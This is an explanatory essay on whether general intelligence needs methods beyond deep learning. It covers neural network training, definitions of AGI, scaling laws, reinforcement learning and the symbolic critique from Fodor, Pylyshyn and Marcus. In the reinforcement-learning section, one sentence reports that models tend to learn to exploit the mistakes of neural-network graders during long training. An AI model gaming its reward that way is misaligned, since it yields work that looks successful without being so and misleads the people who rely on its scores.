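# Whether general intelligence requires many distinct capabilities beyond deep learning

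## Deep learning, other AI methods and the meaning of "general"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of things a human mind can. Almost all of today's leading AI systems use deep learning, a family of methods in which developers train networks of simple numerical units on very large numbers of examples. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning is enough for AGI. Some expect one learning method, given enough computation and data, to produce every ability that general intelligence involves. Others expect a general system to also need other kinds of components, such as logical rules, explicit models of probability or diagrams of cause and effect. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it depends on what people mean by "deep learning", "general" and "need".

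### How deep learning works

AI is the broadest of the terms. The chapter *What is deep learning* in François Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* describes it as the effort to automate intellectual tasks that people normally do. That includes programs that learn nothing, such as early chess programs, which followed rules that programmers had typed in. Machine learning is the part of AI in which people supply examples and a way of scoring answers, and an algorithm searches for the rules. Deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

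A neural network consists of units called neurons, named for their loose resemblance to brain cells. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3 has a weighted sum of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. A common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output here is 0.7.

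Suppose the right answer was 1. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. This example uses the squared difference, which is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Gradient descent reduces the loss by calculating how steeply it would change if each weight increased slightly, then moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The slope is 2 × (0.7 − 1) × 2 = −1.2 for the first weight and 2 × (0.7 − 1) × 1 = −0.6 for the second. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.56 and the second from −0.3 to −0.27. The same inputs now give 0.85, and the loss has dropped to 0.0225.

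Large networks do this with billions of weights, using an algorithm called backpropagation to compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Nobody specifies what the inner layers should detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image-processing network might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

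A large language model (LLM) is a network that developers first train to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The network processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label anything and the training set can be enormous. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw mostly on the most relevant parts of the text so far. For a recent example of the scale, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a larger model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further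 on smaller sets of good answers.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model on results. DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the researchers had the model write 16 attempts, each showing its working before a final answer. A simple program rewarded correct answers and gave a further reward for following the required layout. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the group average and adjusted the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all earn the same layout reward, each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The researchers supplied no human examples of reasoning at this stage and did not grade the working. Even so, the model's average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose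 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its steps and try alternatives.

Pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of human text, so one cannot conclude that it learned to reason from nothing. The method also works best where a program can check the answer. The DeepSeek team avoided using neural networks as graders for reasoning problems, because a model tends to learn to exploit the graders' mistakes during long training. For its 2026 model, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction-following, then trained a single network to imitate them all. This divides the labour in a sense, but the specialists and the final network all use deep learning.

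### What surrounds the network, and what might replace it

Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that adds web access, content processing and a chat interface to several models. Developers increasingly call the software around a model its harness, although *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the concept is not yet settled. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the harness to the rest of the vehicle. The harness selects the text that goes into the model, carries out the model's requests to run a command or open a web page, keeps notes between sessions, and tests whether the job was done. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) explains that a better harness can improve results with the same model.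 Much of a harness is ordinary program code, which makes it awkward to credit everything such a system does to deep learning.

Ordinary code belongs to symbolic AI, the oldest rival tradition to deep learning. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, so that from "all ravens are birds" and "Rex is a raven" a program can derive "Rex is a bird". It is usually combined with search, which tries sequences of moves or inferences until one reaches the goal. This approach dominated the field from the 1950s to the late 1980s. It worked well for chess and other well-defined problems, but badly for recognizing images or speech, where nobody could write down adequate rules.

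In *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton trace the difference between symbolic AI and deep learning to how each represents a concept. A symbol has no internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. A neural network represents the word "Tuesday" as a vector, a long list of numbers, that closely resembles the vector for "Thursday". Whatever the network learns about one day therefore largely carries over to the other, without anyone stating a rule.

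Probabilistic programs and graph-based methods also come up regularly in the dispute. A probabilistic program uses random choices to describe how some data might have arisen, and an inference algorithm works backwards from the data to those choices. For example, if a program first picks whether a patient has flu and then whether she has a fever, the algorithm can take an observed fever and return the probability of flu. Graph-based methods represent things as nodes and their relations as links, as in a family tree or a diagram of causes and effects. These methods overlap with deep learning. Attention, for example, allows a neural network to work directly on sets and graphs.

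### Three definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). For them, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They made this exact by adding up how well the agent does in every environment that a computer could describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

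Here π is the agent, μ is an environment in the set E of all environments, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and earns little reward in the others. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. No algorithm can calculate K exactly, so the formula works better as an ideal than as a test. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings and decline to list the capacities it must have. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities, possibly including some that humans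 lack.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects to any definition of intelligence based on skill alone, because developers can raise a system's skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. A lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game if it stored enough situations, but it would be useless at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills, given how much the new tasks differ from what it has met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

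Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but much worse at finding the longest one. They can solve puzzles in two dimensions, struggle in three and fail in four. He concludes that "general" can only mean general over some range of tasks, and he considers the human range the sensible one to use. He designed the ARC puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to measure generality over that range.

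The most concrete of the definitions comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. An AGI, for them, matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow a map of human abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test results, and they score ten domains at 10% each:

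- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills. They concede that equal weights are one choice among many and that a total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% but could not store memories would in practice have amnesia. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. For example, developers may paste a whole project into a model's working memory because the model cannot retain what it learned the day before.

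The definitions can lead to different judgments of the same machine. If a model passed all ten sets of tests, including memory, after training on tens of trillions of words, Hendrycks and colleagues would count it as an AGI. Chollet would ask how much of its skill came from the volume of data, and might rate its intelligence as modest. Its score under Legg and Hutter's formula would depend only on how it performs from now on, not on its training history or its resemblance to a human adult.

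*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using the well-educated adult as a standard of general intelligence because human cognition is not general either. It prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's position. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the precision of the adult standard but finds it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so good test results do not establish general intelligence. They cite Legg and Hutter in support, which is slightly odd because Legg and Hutter's measure is based only on behaviour.

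None of these definitions specifies a method, so people can agree on what AGI is and still disagree about how to build it. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics, both signed the Hendrycks paper.

### Abilities, methods and design

People in this debate often conflate three questions. Does general intelligence consist of many distinct abilities? If so, do those abilities need different methods? And if they do, must designers build those methods in, or can a system learn them? Answering yes to the first question does not settle the last. As arithmetic shows, an artificial mind need not have many different parts just because the mind does many different things.

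Reading and arithmetic are plausibly distinct abilities, since a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also put them in separate domains.

A language model might do arithmetic entirely within its network. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes an addition module inside a trained model that represents numbers as positions on circles. On a circle with ten positions, like a clock with ten hours, 6 plus 8 lands on 4. The module does the same sum in parallel on circles of other sizes, such as five and two, and the combined positions identify the answer. It needs further circles as well, because these three cannot distinguish 14 from 24. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead reports separate circuits for separate digit positions, and treats the general question of how language models do arithmetic as still open. On either account, no programmer wrote the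 procedure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same point about language models generally in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, saying that they learn their own strategies during training. So arithmetic here is a distinct ability, but it relies on deep learning just as reading does, and the designers built in nothing special for it.

The system might instead call a calculator. The model writes a request, the harness runs the calculator, and the number 14 comes back as text. The system has the same ability as before, but the adding is now done by a symbolic method that a designer put there. In an intermediate case, the harness offers only a general programming language, and the model can write its own adding program. The method is still symbolic, but the model wrote it using the designers' tool for running code.

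Addition is an easy case and may be a poor guide to planning or causal reasoning. But it does show that a list of abilities alone, however long, is not enough to establish that a system needs more than one method.

Design is also a matter of degree, since every neural network embodies human choices about its layers, loss and training data. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does well in the real world must therefore start from some assumptions that suit it. Researchers disagree about how specific these assumptions should be. Attention builds in a very general assumption. Chollet argued in 2019 for much more specific ones, and wanted designers to hard-code basic knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and elementary geometry.

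The claim that AGI will need something beyond deep learning is much stronger than the claim that it will need something beyond LLMs. LLMs are only one kind of deep learning system, and a network that learns to predict video or control a robot need not be a language model. In their lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton list serious gaps, including learning with little supervision, coping with situations unlike the training data, and tasks that people solve by deliberate steps. They present these as challenges for deep learning to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise suggest that the missing long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. Such a system would go beyond today's LLMs but would still be deep learning. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a logic engine is claiming that deep learning is not enough, even if their design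 keeps an LLM at its centre.

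## The case that one learning method at scale is enough

People who think deep learning is enough usually accept that general intelligence involves many abilities, but they deny that anyone has to design those abilities one by one. In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes this view. He thinks the techniques used in modern AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. He writes that, from a distance, modern AI might still look like older software, with a different technique for each capability.

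### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He explained that the available computing power barely changes during a single project, so building in human knowledge is often the quickest way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer period, computing gets far cheaper and general methods overtake those that rely on human knowledge, which can even hinder the general methods when it is built in.

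Sutton gives four examples. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching a huge number of positions on special hardware, while many researchers were still trying to program strong players' understanding of the game. Go took another twenty years. Early programs used human knowledge to reduce the amount of search, but the ones that beat the best players combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants to a US government competition in the 1970s built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that did more computation. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges and particular shapes, but neural networks that assumed much less later did better.

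The examples relied partly on human knowledge. Grandmasters helped to tune how Deep Blue judged positions, and the vision networks used convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. On vision, though, later evidence favours Sutton. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) replaced convolution with a transformer, which assumes much less about images. Convolution's built-in assumption helped only when data was scarce. After training on about a million images, the transformer did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after 300 million it matched or beat them.

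Sutton names two general methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning. Search comes from the symbolic tradition, and Deep Blue, which relied on it, hardly learned at all. So the lesson counts against building in knowledge of particular subjects, but it leaves open whether the best general method is a neural network. It also doesn't specifically support LLMs, because they learn from text that people wrote, which could be described either as exploiting computation or as a new way of relying on human knowledge.

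Sutton himself has become a critic of LLMs. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal by which to judge one outcome better than another. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he added that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and that ordinary generative AI cannot evaluate them. He made exceptions for systems such as AlphaProof, which works on mathematics, and Claude Code, which writes software, because proof checkers and program tests evaluate their output. Leading language models now often train and work with such checks, so this criticism applies less to them than to a bare text predictor.

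Sutton has more recently gone further, calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, about the company he started with Khurram Javed. He estimates that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which accompanies a podcast interview.

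Sutton still disagrees with people who want to build in logic or physics. In a July 2026 talk, reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he repeated that researchers should let agents discover such things for themselves. He wants a better general learner that keeps learning as it acts, and he admits he cannot build it yet.

### The scaling law

The Bitter Lesson is a generalization from history and gives no figures. Scaling laws are an attempt to measure how much a model improves as it grows. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

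$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the model's average loss when it predicts the next token. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token that the model gave a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that it gave a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6.

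The right-hand side splits this loss into a floor and two penalties:

- **E**, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.
- **A/Nᵃ** is the penalty for limited size, where N is the number of weights, or parameters. The published values are A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
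- **B/Dᵇ** is the penalty for limited data, where D is the number of training tokens. The published values are B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

The exponents determine how fast the penalties shrink. Using ten times as many weights divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and using ten times as many tokens divides the data penalty by about 1.9.

| Weights | Training tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
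|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | about 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | about 1.81 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much. Its total loss is only 6% lower, although the part above the floor halves. The typical (geometric average) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

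Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to design a model named Chinchilla, with the 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens in the table. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla took about the same computation to train and did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

The exact coefficients proved less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit has a floor of about 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, and it gives losses of roughly 1.97 and 1.89 for the two models in the table. Loss still falls smoothly with scale, but the floor is hard to estimate precisely, and so is the amount of improvement left. Both formulas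 describe one type of model trained on one mixture of text, so a developer today would have to fit new coefficients.

### From predicting text to general ability

The scaling hypothesis is the further claim that enlarging a general learning method in this way will eventually produce general intelligence. Since a lower loss only shows better prediction, supporting the hypothesis requires an argument that better prediction brings broader ability.

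The argument starts from the fact that people write while they are calculating, remembering, planning, persuading or describing events. A model can lower its loss quite a lot by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but after that, its remaining errors are increasingly in words that depend on what the writer knew or worked out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit. Grammar allows any name, so the model must have drawn some inference from the clues to give the right one a high probability. Because gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve prediction, it pushes the model towards approximating the process that produced the text.

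Memorizing the text would also lower the loss, but the model is too small to memorize all of it. At about four characters per token, 1.4 trillion tokens take roughly 5.6 terabytes, while seventy billion weights at two bytes each take 0.14 terabytes, one-fortieth as much. The model therefore has to use regularities in the text, and a procedure for addition takes much less space than a list of every sum. This is why Pachocki calls a model a compressor as well as a predictor. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, because an ideal code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a 50% chance takes one bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

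This establishes an incentive but doesn't guarantee the outcome. Gradient descent may settle on shortcuts that work on the training text but fail elsewhere. Some of what people do is also rarely written down, such as the failed attempts behind a published proof. Critics go further and argue that networks do not reliably learn certain operations, such as applying a rule to arbitrary objects.

### Reward and the compute hypothesis

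*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, makes a parallel argument about agents. It hypothesizes that the abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise from maximizing reward in a rich enough environment. Suppose a squirrel's only aim is to avoid hunger. To eat all year, it has to recognize good nuts, control its limbs, plan for winter, remember where it buried its food and mislead other squirrels that might steal it. The squirrel needs no separate goal for memory or social intelligence, because both help it get food.

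The argument explains well why one agent would have many abilities and why they would work together, but it is less informative about method. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and a real squirrel starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over millions of years. A designer could accept the hypothesis and still build a planner into the agent by hand, if that earned the agent more reward.

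Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version that covers both prediction and reward. In February 2026, also in an interview with Patel, he said he still believed a hypothesis that he had called the "big blob of compute" in 2017. On this hypothesis, clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as everything else grows. He also included some numerical techniques that keep training stable. The objective can be predicting text or earning reward, and he said reinforcement learning was now showing the same kind of steady gains with scale that pretraining had shown.

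Amodei's list includes more than compute. Choosing broad, high-quality data and a suitable objective takes a lot of human judgment. But people use this judgment to decide what the system learns from, and they don't need to build a separate mechanism for each ability.

### Falling error and new abilities

The scaling law predicts loss, but nobody has a comparable formula for predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and a model goes from giving those tokens a 1% chance to giving them 90%. That improvement could be enough to pass an exam it would otherwise fail, yet it lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. Small differences in accuracy per step can also have large effects on long tasks. If a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets 90% of steps right will finish about one attempt in 200,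 while a model that gets 99% right will finish about 60% of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring makes many steady improvements look like sudden jumps.

Defenders of the scaling hypothesis can reply that they do not need to know which ability comes next, as long as new ones keep appearing as loss falls. Pachocki's essay is the most direct evidence for this so far. He published the average loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's base models, which are the models after pretraining. OpenAI measured this loss on company code that it had held back from training, so the values are not comparable with Hoffmann and colleagues' losses on general text.

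| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the correct next token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

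The figures are good evidence for Raschka's conclusion that pretraining has not stopped improving, but weaker evidence that lower loss caused the new abilities. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly everything about these models was improving over time, so some correlation was to be expected. Loss also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens during this period, which can shift the numbers. However, Microsoft has since reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base on the same test set, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

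OpenAI plotted loss against date, but Raschka would have preferred to see it plotted against training computation. The chart cannot test the scaling law because it does not separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better ideas. Pachocki credits the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but does not say how much each contributed. At Anthropic, better ideas seem to have played a large part. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his disclosure that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed.

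This is a problem for anyone who expects more hardware alone to produce general intelligence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Sutskever now says the field has left an "age of scaling" and returned to an age of research with bigger computers. But research that makes one general learning method more efficient is quite different from research that adds a logic engine to it, and nothing in the loss figures suggests that the labs needed a logic engine to lower loss.

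### Limited data

The formula also shows why data could become a bottleneck. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even a model of unlimited size would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. That is worse than the 1.81 of the larger model in the earlier example, which was trained on ten times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek's 2026 model used 33 trillion, so another tenfold increase would exceed the estimated supply.

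Developers can stretch the supply of training data by reusing text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit fell off after that. Developers can also use images, video and private records, or have models write new training material. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts, so the supply depends on the number of useful tasks and checks rather than on how much people have written.

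Sutton would accept learning from experience but not the synthetic text, which he and Javed call "a big mistake" in an interview that Sequoia Capital published. They think a learner has to keep correcting itself against the real world because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. The fall in loss during 2026 suggests that the data shortage has not yet stopped pretraining from improving, at least on code, but it does not show how long the workarounds will last. People become competent with far less text, which raises the separate issue of data efficiency.

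### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much recent progress came from outside pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. Faisal reports figures from his essay showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

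So loss alone is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. But GPT-4.5 does not show that pretraining had stopped helping. It beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and that is a fairer comparison than one with o1 and o3 because, unlike them, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

For a similar reason, the loss doesn't reflect the gains from longer reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes it much more capable without reducing its perplexity, which measures only how well the model predicts the next token of existing text.

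These gains are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining alone is enough. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that deep learning is enough, since reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the same network, and longer reasoning runs that network for more steps. Both methods also fit Sutton's lesson, because they use extra computation to get better results without anyone programming in how to solve the problem. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both. Others think Anthropic's progress sped up because coding agents helped. If nostalgebraist is right, the same general technique sped up progress at two companies at different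 times.

The claim that one learning method is enough can still become untestable if "one learning method" is defined too loosely. Prediction and reward are different training signals, and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems usually relies on tasks and grading programs that people have prepared. The graders need not be part of the finished system, so using them does not show that an intelligent system must contain symbolic components. How far the training carries over to other work matters more. If practice on mathematics and code makes a model better at law, management or laboratory work, developers have found something close to the hypothesised general learner. If they have to build a new set of tasks for each occupation, much of the system's breadth will come from human labour, the dependence that Sutton warned about in 2019.

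## The case for adding symbols and rules

Supporters of symbolic AI think a generally intelligent system must be able to apply a rule to any input, including inputs that were not in its training data, and do so every time, as an ordinary computer program does. They doubt that a neural network will learn to do this, whereas the scaling view holds that a network will learn any operation that lowers its error.

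### Systematicity

The argument goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against the neural networks of the day as a theory of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They started from the observation that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity.

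If the mind uses symbols, it is easy to explain why someone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John." The mind stores the thought as a structure with slots, such as LOVES(x, y), and puts John in the first slot and Mary in the second. The reverse thought swaps the two names, so a system that can build one thought has what it needs to build the other. A neural network's units and weights don't guarantee this. One could train a network to represent "John loves Mary" and leave it with no way to represent the reverse.

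Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a designer can build a network that runs a symbolic program. They argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the hardware works, much as transistors do in a laptop. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants networks to replace symbols. Either networks cannot explain systematicity and are an inadequate theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing symbols and so do not replace them.

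Symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer could write a fully symbolic grammar in which John can only love and Mary can only be loved. Systematicity comes from a rule that lets any name fill either slot, and training might push a network towards such a rule too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is also about what a mind computes, not how it came to compute it. If gradient descent builds something equivalent to LOVES(x, y) inside a network, they could be right about minds without Sutton being wrong about how to make one.

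### Copying a number

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, tested the argument with an experiment small enough to follow by hand. He published it in 1998 and describes it again in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). The task is to copy a four-digit binary number. The training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself. All four end in 0, which makes them even.

People see at once that the rule is to copy the number, so they copy 1111 as 1111. A multilayer perceptron, the simplest type of deep network, correctly copies new even numbers such as 1110 and 0110 but typically turns 1111 into 1110 and 0011 into 0010. Adding layers or units did not help.

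Gradient descent explains why the network does not learn to copy the last digit. The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it have a slope of zero and stay at their starting values. The unit that produces the last output digit gets the lowest loss by always giving 0. The other output units learn to copy, but each has its own weights, so what they learn does not carry over to the last one.

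A program can return any number it is given with one line, f(x) = x. Here x is a variable, a placeholder for any value. Variable binding ties x to a particular value, such as 1111. The program applies the same operation to every value, so it doesn't need examples of odd numbers first. Marcus argues that people have this ability from an early age. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in a pattern like "la ta ta" recognized the pattern in new syllables.

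The example is weaker evidence against modern networks than it appears. "Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the training data equally well, so a learner will favor the first rule only if it is already biased toward it. Designers can build in that bias without explicit symbols by using the same weights for every digit. Convolution shares weights across an image, and transformers share them across the positions in a text. Marcus accepts that people can find fixes for this particular task and that the outcome depends heavily on how they encode it. He thinks the underlying weakness is general, though later experiments on new combinations of familiar parts have had mixed results.

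### Marcus's programme

Marcus made the wider case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which lists ten problems. One was how much data networks needed. If someone explains that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21, a person can immediately say whether they have one, but the networks of the time could not learn from a definition. Another was poor transfer. A system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle up slightly. When other researchers added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also objected that networks treated a sentence as a flat string of words, with no natural way to represent one clause inside another. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, also lists his objections that networks were opaque, made poor use of prior knowledge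 and could not tell causes from correlations.

Some of the examples are out of date. Language models now learn a word like "schmister" from a single sentence. In 2020 Marcus quoted output from GPT-2, an early language model. Given a prompt in which two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-2 continued that there were now seventeen. Today's leading models answer such questions easily. Marcus can still argue that models are less reliable on unfamiliar problems, but he needs harder problems to show it.

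The 2020 paper was more constructive. Its goal was what Marcus called robust AI, a system that applies its knowledge as flexibly and reliably as an ordinary adult. He proposed four things to work on, roughly in this order:

1. A hybrid architecture that combines deep learning with operations over variables.
2. A large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, such as the fact that liquid tends to escape from a broken bottle. The system would learn most of this, but would start with basic frameworks for time, space and causality.
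3. Reasoning that draws new conclusions from the knowledge. For example, a robot with general facts about containers and liquids could work out how to use an oddly shaped kettle.
4. Cognitive models, which are records of a particular situation that the system updates as things change. A reader of *Romeo and Juliet* needs one to keep track of what Romeo believes at each point in the play.

Doug Lenat's Cyc project, launched in 1984, shows the appeal and the drawbacks of explicit knowledge. Cyc can draw subtle conclusions about who knows what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers have translated the plot into formal logic by hand. The project took thousands of person-years, and Marcus admits that most people who know of it consider it a failure.

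He therefore does not want to go back to purely symbolic AI. Operations over variables do not provide a way to learn from data, which deep learning does well. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should be supplemented rather than disappear, and in 2020 that his plan did not require abandoning it. He was less sure that it would remain the dominant way for machines to learn.

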